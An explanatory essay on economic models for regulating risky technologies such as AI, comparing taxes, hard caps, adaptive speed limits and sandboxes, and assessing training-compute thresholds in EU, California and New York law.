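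### Why a tax gets the trial wrong

Economists usually recommend a tax that makes a company pay for the harm it does to others. Guerreiro and colleagues find that this tax works if the developer and the regulator hold the same beliefs about the harm, because the developer then faces the full social cost and chooses the right trial on its own. Without the tax, a developer that bears none of the harm to others would skip the trial and release the technology to everyone.

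A tax on actual damage fails when the developer is more optimistic than the regulator. In the example above, suppose the developer puts the probability of harm at 10 percent and the regulator puts it at 45 percent. The developer expects to pay 0.30 per user. If it can charge users the full benefit of 1, it expects a profit of 0.70 per user and releases the system to everyone. The regulator expects society to lose 0.35 per user. A larger tax would help here, but a developer who is sure there will be no harm would ignore a tax of any size.

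The regulator could instead charge the developer in advance, based on its own estimate of the harm. This fixes most of the problem but not the size of the trial. An optimistic developer thinks good results are more likely, so it overvalues the information and wants too large a trial. The regulator could correct for this if it knew what the developer believed, but developers would pretend to be more worried than they are to pay less. If the regulator sets one tax for all developers, the trial will be too large for some and too small for others.

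A hard cap on the number of trial users avoids this. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that developers are never more pessimistic than the regulator, so every developer wants a trial at least as large as the cap allows, and all of them choose the cap. The regulator doesn't need to know why each developer wants more. (A tax that took all the revenue of any developer who exceeded the cap would amount to a cap.) The cap also works if a developer could not afford to pay for a large disaster, whereas a tax on actual damage would then deter too little even if everyone agreed about the risk.

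This is a good argument for caps, but it covers only one of the things a regulator doesn't know. The regulator still needs estimates of κ, α and the harm itself to choose the right cap. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that liability for damage can work well where developers know much more than regulators, both broadly agree about the risks, and courts can trace harm to its source. They see the American approach to AI as closer to that case, and the European Union's bans and sandboxes as closer to their own rule.

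### Harms that come late, need scale or stay hidden

All three models can lead to bad decisions if harm takes too long to appear. In Gans's reversible case, full adoption was worthwhile up to a 50 percent probability of harm because one period of full use always revealed whether the technology was harmful. The limit drops to 40 percent if a harmful technology has only an even chance of being detected in that period, and returns to 33 percent, the limit without learning, if the harm never appears that early. Guerreiro and colleagues account for this problem by letting short-run and long-run harm differ and by leaving some uncertainty after every trial. They note that a developer might rightly withdraw a system after a fairly good trial if too much uncertainty remained. Acemoglu and Lensman's λ already sets an average delay of 20 years, but a planner who overestimated λ would become confident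 too soon. If the true rate were 0.02 instead of 0.05, the probability of disaster after 40 years without one would be about 10 percent, not 3.3 percent.

Some harms appear only when enough people use a technology. A few thousand people with a new tool for making disinformation will probably not change an election, while fifty million might. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, total harm grows with the number of users, but any trial, however small, has some chance of revealing it. A trial below a harm's threshold has no such chance. In Gans's irreversible example, the probability of harm starts at 30 percent and adoption at 58 percent. If nothing goes wrong, the probability falls to about 15 percent and society expands to full adoption. But if the harm appears only above 60 percent adoption, its absence at 58 percent is not evidence of safety, and the probability should still be 30 percent.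 A regulator can guard against this mistake by expanding in several steps and treating each new scale as a new test, though none of the three models fully works out this approach.

Finally, the regulator has to see the evidence. Acemoglu and Lensman's planner and Gans's planner observe any harm that comes to light, and Guerreiro and colleagues assume that trial results are public. In practice, regulators often depend on the developer for this evidence, as California did for the video of the Cruise collision. In the earlier example, the system had a 45 percent chance of being harmful. If the trial always shows the developer the truth but bad results reach the regulator only half the time, the probability of harm is still 29 percent when the regulator hears nothing bad. Approval is then worth 0.13 per user on average, so the regulator would approve the system, even though the developer may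 already know that it is harmful. If the results were public, the regulator would approve the system only if it were safe.

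## Caps and speed limits when the developer learns more than the regulator

A regulator that can't see a developer's trial results may not know what the developer could have learned, or whether there was anything to learn. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, look for a rule that still works when the regulator knows this little. Their answer is a hard cap on how far the developer may take the technology, which the regulator adjusts only when its own evidence changes.

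### A firm that learns in private

In the model, the technology is either good or harmful, and nobody knows which at the start. The firm and the regulator begin with the same probability μ that it is good. The technology's level, l, measures how far the firm has developed or deployed it. The firm raises l from zero and chooses when to stop, but it can never lower l, because people don't forget how to build something once they have learned. The firm learns about the technology as l rises, and only the firm sees what it learns. For any given probability that the technology is good, the firm wants at least as much development as is best for society, either because other people bear part of the harm or because the firm takes a large share of the gains.

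The regulator announces the total amount the firm must pay for each level at which it might stop. It doesn't know how quickly the firm will learn, or whether it will learn at all. It therefore judges each payment schedule by the lowest average payoff to society that any learning process could produce, and picks the schedule with the highest such payoff.

A simple case shows how far the two sides can disagree. The firm gains l if the technology is good and loses l if it is harmful. Society gains and loses the same amounts, but a harmful technology also costs it l². The expected payoffs are

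firm: (2μ − 1)l

society: (2μ − 1)l − (1 − μ)l².

The firm wants to go on without limit whenever μ is above one half. Society's best level is (2μ − 1)/[2(1 − μ)].

| Probability that the technology is good | Level the firm wants | Level society wants |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.55 | No limit | 0.11 |
| 0.8 | No limit | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | No limit | 4 |
| 0.99 | No limit | 49 |

If the shared starting belief is 0.8, a firm that has reached level 1 and privately lowered the probability to 0.55 will still continue, although society would want it to stop. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this weak optimism, a belief favourable enough for the developer to continue but not for the regulator to want it to.

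### Why a fixed fee and a hard cap give the best guarantee

In the 2024 version of the model, the regulator counts the firm's payments as a gain to society. One possibility it has to allow for is that the firm learns nothing. Such a firm will pay at most what it expects to earn, 0.6l, so society's payoff and the payment together come to at most

(0.6l − 0.2l²) + 0.6l,

which peaks at 1.8 when l is 3. No schedule can guarantee more than 1.8.

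The regulator can achieve this by charging a fee of 1.8 to take part and setting a hard cap at level 3. A firm that learns nothing pays the fee, develops to level 3 and just breaks even. Society's average payoff before counting the fee is then zero, since 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 12 = 0. If the firm learns something, society can only do better. For example, suppose the firm discovers at level 1 whether the technology is harmful, and stops there if it is. Society then loses 2 instead of 12 when the technology is harmful, and the average total, including the fee, rises from 1.8 to 3.8. The same holds for any other learning process, because a firm that chooses to stop early has become pessimistic, and society, being more cautious than the firm, would also want to stop.

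This works only if the fee doesn't depend on how far the firm goes. A charge of 0.6 per unit would also raise 1.8 at level 3. But if the firm's belief fell to 0.75 before it began, it would expect to gain only 0.5 per unit and wouldn't start, though society would still want level 1. Koh and Sanguanmoo therefore set the marginal tax (the tax on the next unit of development) at zero up to the cap. The firm then responds fully to what it learns until it reaches the cap, where it must stop whatever it believes.

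The cap of 3 is twice society's best level only because the regulator counts the fee. That makes sense only if the regulator values the revenue and doesn't treat the firm's payment as an equal loss to society. In a November 2025 revision, Koh and Sanguanmoo leave revenue out because the government could hand it back. There is then no fee, and the cap drops to 1.5, which guarantees society 0.45. This version suits a regulator concerned with harm, since at level 3 the risk cancels the entire expected benefit. The regulator can also set this cap without knowing what the firm stands to gain.

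### How quiet progress breeds weak optimism

Without a cap, a firm that learns as it goes can be less safe than one that learns nothing. If the starting probability of a good technology is lowered to 0.4, a firm that learns nothing expects to lose 0.2 per unit and stays out. With an early test that a good technology always passes and a harmful one fails about 45 percent of the time, the firm may go ahead. After a pass, which happens 73 percent of the time, the probability of a good technology is 0.55 and the firm develops as far as it can. If the highest possible level is 10, society's average payoff after a pass is 0.1 × 10 − 0.45 × 100 = −44. Counting the chance of a failed test, the test lowers society's average payoff from 0 to about −32, even though the firm reads the result correctly and gains about 0.7 on average.

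This is a bad-news process in a single step. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that when the firm wants to go further than society and no cap prevents it, the learning process that harms society most is always of this type. Good technologies reach the highest level, as they should, but so do as many harmful ones as possible, because each step without bad news makes the firm just confident enough to take the next.

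A firm that dislikes risk is harder to lead astray, since it wants more confidence before each further step. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that society's losses can still grow without bound. In one of their examples, the loss from a harmful technology grows exponentially with its level, and faster for society than for the firm. With losses of e^l for the firm and e^(3l) for society, the firm will go beyond about level 0.7 only if the odds that the technology is good keep rising by a factor of 7.4 per unit. A bad-news process can supply exactly that:

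| Level | Firm's probability that the technology is good, after no bad news | Chance that it is harmful and still in development | Society's loss if harmful | Chance × loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% | 20 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 1.5% | 403 | 5.9 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 8,103 | 16 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.03% | 162,755 | 44 |

By level 4 the firm is right to be almost certain, but the expected loss is still rising. For payoffs of this kind, that happens whenever society's loss grows more than twice as fast as the firm's.

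Taxing each unit of development slows the firm down but doesn't remove the danger. The 2025 revision includes an example in which technology raises or lowers everyone's consumption, and society's risk aversion, on a standard scale, is 2. Under such a tax, society's worst-case payoff levels off at about −3 if the firm's risk aversion is 1.6, but has no lower bound if it is 1.4. A regulator could hardly measure a firm's risk aversion that precisely. A tax that rises steeply enough does work, but it is then effectively a cap.

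These results describe the worst case, which may be rare, but the kind of learning involved is familiar. Koh and Sanguanmoo have in mind large, infrequent harms, such as a pandemic that starts in a laboratory or a crash set off by a new financial product. Nuclear accidents follow a similar pattern.

### Moving the cap on the regulator's own evidence

Society can lose most of the technology's value under the cap when the firm has good news. If the firm privately reaches a probability of 0.99, society would like it to go to level 49, which gives society 24 on average. A cap of 1.5 reduces that to 1.4. But a firm at 0.55 also wants to go on, and it will claim to be at 0.99 if that gets it a higher cap. Society would lose more than 1,000 if that firm reached level 49. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that asking the firm for reports can't improve the worst-case guarantee, however the regulator ties later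 payments to earlier reports.

So the regulator should raise the cap only on evidence it has itself. If public evidence raises the regulator's belief from 0.8 to 0.9, the cap goes from 1.5 to 4. If the evidence lowers it to 0.7, the cap falls to 0.67, and a firm already past that level has to stop where it is. These caps assume that the regulator expects to learn nothing more. If it expected the truth to come out publicly at level 2, and the highest possible level were 10, it should let the firm go to 2 at once. Doing so is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 6 = 6.8 on average, compared with 0.45 for stopping at 1.5. An adaptive cap can therefore start higher than a fixed one, provided that the regulator sees the results.

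A regulator who knew more about the firm's learning could do much better with a tax. If it knew that the firm would find out, before starting, whether the probability was 0.99 or 0.55, it could charge 0.5 per unit above level 0.11 and set a cap at 49. The firm would pay the charge and continue if the probability was 0.99, because it would expect to gain 0.98 per unit, but would stop at 0.11 if it was 0.55, because it would expect only 0.1. Society would gain about 13.6 on average, thirty times what it gains under the cap of 1.5. But if the regulator were wrong and the firm had learned nothing, the firm would expect 0.6 per unit, pay the charge and go to 49, and society would lose about 450.

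Koh and Sanguanmoo argue in the revision that a regulator gives up little by using the cap. If the regulator learns fast, the cap adjusts quickly. If it learns slowly, they say, even a regulator who put probabilities on every kind of firm would want a hard limit somewhere, as long as those probabilities were spread widely enough. The argument about fast learning is convincing. The argument about slow learning shows that some cap is wise, but not that it should be as low as 1.5. The better rule in the example above also had a cap, at 49. The low cap makes most sense when the regulator has little idea what the firm can find out, which Koh and Sanguanmoo think is often true of AI. A regulator gives up less by using the low cap in drug trials, where it sees much of the same data as the company.

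### Speed limits when time also teaches

So far the firm has learned only by raising l. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) adds learning by waiting. It uses a grid with the technology's level on one axis and time on the other. Each point represents what people know once the technology has reached that level by that date, and they know more at higher levels and later dates. Ten years with a technology at a low level may teach different things from one year at a high level, and neither is necessarily the better source. Someone with both sets of evidence might still know less than someone who had watched the high level for ten years, for example if a side effect appears only in heavy users after a decade. The firm's path across the grid can stay level or rise, but never fall.

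The rule with the best guarantee is now an adaptive speed limit. The regulator uses public evidence to set the highest permitted level for each date, and the firm pays no tax below it. Each limit is the level the regulator would choose for that date if it ran the technology itself and knew only what it knows now. Despite its name, the rule limits the technology's level at each date, not the size of each step, so a firm that has fallen behind may catch up in one jump.

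Extending the earlier example to two years shows how waiting changes the limit. The two years have equal weight, the starting probability is 0.8, and the highest possible level is 10. Some evidence becomes public between the first and second years, whatever level the firm has reached.

| What the year reveals | Limit in year one | Limit in year two if no harm appears | Limit in year two if harm appears |
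|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.5 | 1.5 | – |
| Half of harmful technologies | 0.83 | 3.5 | 0.83 |
| Every harmful technology | 0.5 | 10 | 0.5 |

The more a year reveals, the lower the limit should start and the higher it can go afterwards. When the year reveals everything, developing to level l in year one brings 0.6l − 0.2l² that year. Society cannot lower that level in year two if the technology proves harmful, which adds an expected loss of 0.2(l + l²). The best l is 0.5. If the evidence came only from use at level 1 or above, the regulator should start at 1 instead, because it would learn nothing below that level.

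A firm may move more slowly than the limit allows, because it has bad news or wants to keep its options open. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that society also gains when it does. The firm minds risk less than society does, so any slowdown that is worthwhile for the firm is also worthwhile for society.

### A rule the regulator would keep

A regulator that announces a path of limits may later want to change it, and a firm that expects this will plan around it. Koh and Sanguanmoo call a rule time-consistent if there is never a point at which replacing the rest of it would do at least as well against every kind of firm and better against some. A rule can fail this test for several reasons. A firm may stop early to win softer terms. Its choices may rule out the danger the rule was meant to guard against. Or an irreversible step may leave the regulator with no reason to do what it announced.

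The speed limit remains justified in all of these cases. If a firm chooses to stop short of the limit, society would also want it to stop, so the regulator has no reason to encourage it to continue. A firm advancing as fast as the limit allows may be only weakly optimistic, so the case for the limit is as strong as it was at the start.

Many other rules offer the same worst-case guarantee at the outset. They all impose the same limit and never charge the firm more for reaching it than for stopping short, but unlike the speed limit, they reward the firm for continuing. Suppose the regulator in the one-period example promises 0.2 per unit up to level 1.5, and at level 0.5 the firm privately concludes that the probability of a good technology is only 0.45. Without the payment, the firm would expect to lose 0.1 per unit and would stop. With the payment, it expects to gain 0.1 per unit and continues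 to 1.5, and society loses 1.2 on average. The regulator would therefore do better to cancel the remaining payments at level 0.5, so the firm has no reason to believe the promise. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the speed limit is the only time-consistent rule that gives the best guarantee whatever the firm learns and however much it likes risk. Their proof of uniqueness covers technologies with a finite number of levels.

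The analysis so far assumes a regulator who always pursues society's interests. Political pressure is a separate threat. *Regulating AI* (Callander, 2025) describes a race between policymakers and a growing AI industry that is turning into an interest group. If the industry's influence grows as the technology advances, caps and speed limits will be hardest to defend when the stakes are highest.

### Time to repair as well as to learn

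Waiting can also make a technology safer. Researchers may develop a vaccine or a better safety method, and legislators may pass the laws that a new product needs. Koh and Sanguanmoo add this to their model by letting a harmful technology become a good one at some rate. That rate may be lower at high levels of the technology because large-scale harm is harder to repair.

Suppose that in the two-year example, the first year provides no new information, but researchers have a 50% chance of fixing a harmful technology by the end of that year. The probability that the technology is good then rises from 0.8 to 0.9, and the limit rises from 1.5 to 4. If early expansion makes a fix less likely, the first-year limit should be lower than 1.5.

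Here the limit rises without any new observation, only because a year has passed in which a fix was likely. A regulator who overestimates the speed of repair will relax the limit without good reason. Where the regulator can check whether a fix works, it should base the limit on that check rather than on how much time has passed.

### What the limit must measure and whom it must bind

All these results guard against the regulator's ignorance of what the firm learns and how much risk it will take, but not against the regulator's own errors. In the one-period example, a regulator whose initial belief is 0.9 instead of 0.7 sets a cap six times as high, and one who thinks the extra harm is 2l² instead of l² sets a cap half as high. Koh and Sanguanmoo say that they defend the form of the limit but leave open where to set it and who should decide.

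Their judgment that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause was premature shows how hard that is. They argue that more powerful AI systems have since done no significant harm and have taught people a great deal. The lessons do support their view, but the absence of harm is strong evidence only if a dangerous system would probably have done visible damage by now.

The regulator also needs a way to measure l. Koh and Sanguanmoo suggest using the computing power used to train an AI model, the research frontier in synthetic biology, or the number of people using a new financial product. If the firm can double the true level without changing the measured one, a cap of 1.5 allows a true level of 3, at which society's expected benefit is zero. For technologies with several dimensions, Koh and Sanguanmoo show that a boundary covering all of them can replace a single cap, at least when the regulator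 isn't learning, but this helps only with the dimensions the regulator has thought to measure.

Competition between firms causes more problems. Koh and Sanguanmoo model a race between firms as a single firm with a greater taste for risk. Since the cap doesn't depend on the firm's tastes, a race leaves it unchanged. This is reasonable if one limit binds everyone in the race. But if four firms may each go to 1.5 and the harm depends on their total, the total can reach 6, where society expects to lose 3.6. A competitor in another country may also ignore the limit. If the danger comes from the most advanced system anywhere, holding back the domestic firm gives up benefits and prevents little harm. The 2026 proposals to pace frontier AI have to deal with both problems.

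Finally, the regulator has to be able to see a firm approaching the cap and stop it in time. In the model, the penalty for crossing the cap is infinite. A real fine is limited, and it can't bring an irreversible technology back below the cap.

### Asking competing firms

Callander and Li (2024), in *Regulating an Innovative Industry*, find that competition between firms can make it harder, rather than easier, for a regulator to learn what they know. In their model, a regulator decides whether to approve an innovation that may be better or worse than the existing product. Only the firms know how good their new products would be, and the firm with the best one takes the whole market. Each firm lobbies for the decision that would earn it the most, and stays silent if it has nothing to gain.

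A new entrant earns nothing without approval, so an entrant that would win the market asks for it even if its product is harmful. The regulator therefore learns nothing about quality from its request. The incumbent already earns money from the existing product, so it asks for approval only if its new product is better and would win. The regulator can trust that request. But the incumbent doesn't tell the regulator about valuable innovations that would let a rival displace it.

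Callander and Li prove that adding competitors makes this worse for a regulator who is determined to avoid harm and so follows only the incumbent. Suppose, for example, that each firm's new product has an even chance of beating the existing one.

| Firms, including the incumbent | Chance that the best new product beats the existing one | Chance that the regulator approves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
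| 2 | 75% | 38% |
| 5 | 97% | 19% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 10% |

With ten firms, the innovation is almost certainly an improvement, yet the regulator almost always rejects it. A regulator that is less concerned about harm will start approving by default once enough firms compete, but it then approves harmful products whenever an entrant would win.

Callander and Li use FM radio as their historical example. In the 1930s the incumbent, RCA, told the US Federal Communications Commission that FM broadcasts would interfere with AM radio and early television. The commission could not test the claim and restricted FM, which delayed its spread by more than a decade. The case also violates an assumption behind the hard cap, that the firm always wants at least as much development as society does. A cap does not help when the firm would prefer that the technology not advance.

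They suggest partial remedies, such as delaying competition for the new product, encouraging it in the existing market, and allowing takeovers. Their result applies to claims that a regulator can't check. Where firms can provide hard evidence, such as test results that others can repeat, the regulator no longer has to guess at their motives. Relying on such evidence is probably a better remedy than changing the structure of the market.

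### What regulatory sandboxes have shown

Apart from phased drug trials, the closest thing to an adaptive cap in practice is the regulatory sandbox, in which firms test products under limits and with some rules relaxed. In finance, Britain's original scheme let firms test for six months, Britain and Switzerland have capped customers or deposits, and almost every country has excluded some uses. A firm that wants to go further has to persuade the regulator that its product is good for consumers. By 2023 there were about 100 sandbox schemes of all kinds.

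Most of the evidence on results is financial. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite an estimate by Cornelli and colleagues that the British sandbox led new financial technology firms to raise 15 percent more capital. Investors may have invested more because of better products, lighter rules or the regulator's apparent approval. The estimate doesn't distinguish between these reasons or measure whether anyone discovered a harm.

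The law professor Hilary Allen is sceptical of sandboxes. *Regulatory Sandboxes* (Allen 2025) finds little empirical evidence about them ten years after the first one. The existing evidence suggests that sandboxes help the firms taking part, but it doesn't show how sandboxes have affected regulation more broadly or whether the innovations benefit anyone else. Allen also complains that financial regulators have become "cheerleaders and sponsors" for the firms they select. Koh and Sanguanmoo read this as the mistake they use their model to warn about, because a sandbox that rewards firms for continuing makes them less willing to stop when they get bad news.

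Better evidence would include how many products firms changed or withdrew after a test, and how often products caused harm after passing. The second measure matters because a test can work as designed and still miss the main danger. Callander and Li give the example of OxyContin, a painkiller that passed its clinical trials and later caused an epidemic in the United States.

Sandboxes for AI are newer. *Regulatory sandboxes for AI in the majority world* (2025) examines the design and governance of sandboxes in Brazil, Colombia, Mauritius, Mexico, Rwanda and Thailand, and argues that they can speed up learning in countries that have no AI law yet. Article 57 of the EU's AI Act requires member states to set up AI sandboxes. As of November 2025, the deadline was August 2026. A member state can comply without showing that its sandbox has uncovered any harm.

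The Future of Privacy Forum's *Balancing Innovation and Oversight* notes that when an AI sandbox closes, the supervising body often writes a report on the lessons but may share it only within government. A regulator can use a confidential report to justify moving its own limit, but regulators elsewhere can't learn from it, and outsiders can't check whether the limit moved for a good reason.

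## Training compute as a measure of the AI frontier

Koh and Sanguanmoo suggest using training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to measure how far AI has advanced. Laws in the European Union, California and New York already use it to identify the models that need the most scrutiny. A developer can calculate training compute before training starts, whereas reactor-years and driverless miles accumulate only through use. However, training compute is a less reliable guide to a model's capabilities than it used to be, and it has never been a good guide to which harms to expect.

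### How to count it

A language model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It learns from text divided into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to predict what comes next, and about four more to work out how each parameter should change. With N parameters and D tokens,

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D.

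Training compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. If a model's parameter count (N) and amount of training data (D) are unknown, its training compute can be estimated from the hardware instead. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can do 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that speed, 10,000 of these chips would need a little over five weeks to reach 10^25 FLOP. In practice they would need longer, because chips rarely run at full speed.

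A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised that a developer with ten times the compute should use 5.5 times as many parameters but only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and found that the two should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They fitted a formula, known as a scaling law, to the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token:

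L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because the next word isn't always predictable. The next term shrinks as the model gets larger, and the last as it is trained on more text. With a fixed budget, adding parameters means training on fewer tokens, so the developer has to balance the two terms. If α and β are equal, the best number of tokens per parameter is (B/A)^(1/α), whatever the budget. The usual rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), that requires B to be about 2.85 times A when α is about 0.35.

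At 20 tokens per parameter, training compute is 6 × N × 20N, or 120N². A budget of 10^25 FLOP therefore gives

N = √(10^25 ÷ 120) ≈ 289 billion parameters

D = 20 × N ≈ 5.8 trillion tokens.

A training budget of 10^26 FLOP is enough to train a model with about 913 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens. If the scaling exponents for parameters and tokens are both 0.35, ten times as much compute removes about a third of the loss above E, the minimum that scaling cannot reduce.

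Developers no longer always follow the rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter. That ratio gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but a company with millions of users can save money by training a smaller model on more tokens, since a smaller model costs less to run. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) reports that the loss of one small model was still falling at 10,000 tokens per parameter. At 500 tokens per parameter, 10^25 FLOP would train a model with only 58 billion parameters, on 29 trillion tokens.

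### Why a smooth fall in loss can hide a sudden ability

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind tested their advice by training a model called Chinchilla with about the same compute as the company's earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters and was trained on more than four times as much text. It scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0 percent. Forecasters had expected the best score to reach only 63.4 percent by June 2023, more than a year after Chinchilla's result.

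Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher but did worse in four of the 57 subjects. Its unprompted text was about as toxic, with an average score of 0.087 against Gopher's 0.081, so at least one harm hardly changed as the loss fell. Because the loss is an average over all kinds of text, it can hide a change in a rare but dangerous skill, much as Waymo's overall crash rate could hide a poor record on freeways.

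*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) lists tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did much better. In one arithmetic test, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. If dangerous abilities appear this way, tests on smaller models will give little warning of them.

Schaeffer and colleagues (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of the jumps came from the scoring. Most appeared on tests that gave no credit for a partly correct answer. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for arithmetic, the same models improved smoothly. Suppose an answer has ten steps and the model must get them all right:

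| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

In the right-hand column alone, the ability seems to appear from almost nothing, but a researcher who measured single steps would see it coming. Schaeffer and colleagues seem right about the measurement, but this is only partly reassuring for a regulator, because many harms are also all-or-nothing. A cyberattack that fails at its ninth step usually does much less damage than one that succeeds, so the harm could still rise suddenly. Getting a warning requires knowing which steps to measure, which is difficult when the mechanism of harm is unknown.

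Later work has not made specific abilities easy to predict. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, cites a 2024 paper by Schaeffer and others that still found them hard to predict. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* reports that as loss gets lower, smaller reductions bring larger gains in accuracy on practical tasks, so abilities can keep growing even as the loss curve flattens. An October 2026 survey, *Agentic Large Language Models*, still treats the sudden appearance of abilities as a complication for scaling trends, along with "inverse scaling", in which larger models do worse at a task.

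### Effective compute

Better methods achieve the same capability with fewer operations. For example, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that following Hoffmann's advice instead of Kaplan's was equivalent to using 1.75 times as much compute for a model the size of GPT-2, and 4 times as much for PaLM, a much larger Google model.

Effective compute adjusts training compute for such gains. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every h months, then after t months

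effective compute = training compute × 2^(t/h).

The standard estimate, also from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, is that the requirement halves about every eight months, with a 95 percent range of 5 to 14 months. At eight months, there are three halvings in two years, so a capability that took 10^26 FLOP would take 1.25 × 10^25. The range makes a large difference:

| Halving time | Compute needed after two years for what took 10^26 FLOP | Time until it takes 10^25 FLOP |
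|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 3.6 × 10^24 | 17 months |
| 8 months | 1.25 × 10^25 | 27 months |
| 14 months | 3.0 × 10^25 | 47 months |

Developers have also been using more training compute, about four times as much each year by Heim and Koessler's estimate. If the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months, effective compute at the frontier would grow about 11-fold a year.

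A regulator can't measure effective compute directly. The estimates for GPT-2 and PaLM show that a method can help more at a larger scale, so no single conversion rate fits every model. A method may also help more with one ability than another. The eight-month estimate is based on how well models from 2012 to 2023 predict text, so it may not hold for newer models that learn to reason through problems. Heim and Koessler accept that effective compute is a better proxy for risk than raw compute, but think it is too hard to measure for use as a first check. Developers can estimate it more easily because they know their own methods, and some have used it to decide when to test a model for dangers.

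### Capability that the count misses

The formula 6 × N × D estimates the compute used in pretraining, the main run in which a model learns from a large body of text. Developers then improve the model in other ways, such as reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and software rewards the successful attempts. This takes extra compute because the model has to write out every attempt, including those that fail.

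In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pretraining compute, because later training usually took about 1 percent as much, and 14 percent in the largest case they knew of. Yet they also cited estimates that improvements made after pretraining could help a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Their advice is now outdated. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, describes how leading companies, reportedly disappointed by their latest large pretraining runs, turned to models that reason before they answer.

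The AI Act's recitals and New York's law both include later training in the total, but the total may still be a poor measure of capability. Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and then uses another 10 percent of that amount on reinforcement learning. The total is 9.9 × 10^24, still below the EU's threshold of 10^25. If the reinforcement learning improved the model as much as a fivefold increase in pretraining compute would have, the model would be as capable as one pretrained with 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

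Training compute excludes the compute a model uses to answer questions, called inference compute. Answering takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 289 billion parameters uses about 6 × 10^14 FLOP to write 1,000 tokens. If it reasons for a thousand times as long, it uses about 6 × 10^17 FLOP, or one part in 17 million of the 10^25 FLOP used to train it. A user can easily afford that for an important question, and the answer may be much better.

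*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that extra inference compute could make a model below a training compute threshold as powerful as those above it. The effect has limits, because a GPT-4-level model probably could not make good use of 100,000 times its normal inference compute. A law could count inference compute too, but then a model's status would depend on how each customer used it. The paper suggests adding a lower training threshold for systems that can make good use of extra inference compute.

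Distillation creates a different gap. A developer trains a small model on the output of a large one, which passes on some of the large model's ability with much less compute. Suppose a model with 913 billion parameters, trained with 10^26 FLOP, generates 1 trillion tokens, using about 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Training a model with 30 billion parameters on those tokens takes another 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP. The total is about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, or a fifth of the EU threshold, unless the large model's training is also counted under the law.

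New York's legislature tried to close this gap. According to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act* (2026), the law as first signed also covered models distilled from a frontier model if their compute cost more than $5 million. The final definition mentions only training compute.

### The thresholds in law

None of the main legal thresholds is a hard cap. A developer may cross them, but then has to report, test or publish more.

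| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | What crossing it triggers | Who can change it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Notice to the government, with safety-test results and security measures | Secretary of Commerce | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notice to the Commission, model tests, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | European Commission | In force, and enforceable since August 2026 |
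| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Incident reports within 15 days, and a published safety framework for large developers | State legislature | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Transparency reports and incident reports within 72 hours or less, and a published safety framework for large developers | State legislature | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

President Biden issued the US order in October 2023. When Hooker wrote in July 2024, no deployed model had passed its threshold of 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. A month later xAI released Grok-3, the first model that the research group Epoch AI estimates took more than 10^26 FLOP to train. The order also covered models still in training, so it may have prompted some reports, but outsiders knew of no model above the threshold that was publicly released while the order was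 in force.

The EU's threshold creates only a presumption that a model poses a "systemic risk". Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that a developer can contest the presumption with evidence about the model's capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and under its guidance on AI agents, a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. Caputo still expects the threshold to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because officials have too few staff to examine every model.

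California and New York both place some duties on a developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, and more duties if its revenue also exceeds $500 million a year. According to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, the extra duties in New York include registering with the state and regularly summarising the catastrophic risks of models used inside the company. A new state office can write rules under New York's act. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend updates to the state's law each year, but only the legislature can adopt them.

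In December 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that interfere with a light national standard, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. New York still finished its law three months later.

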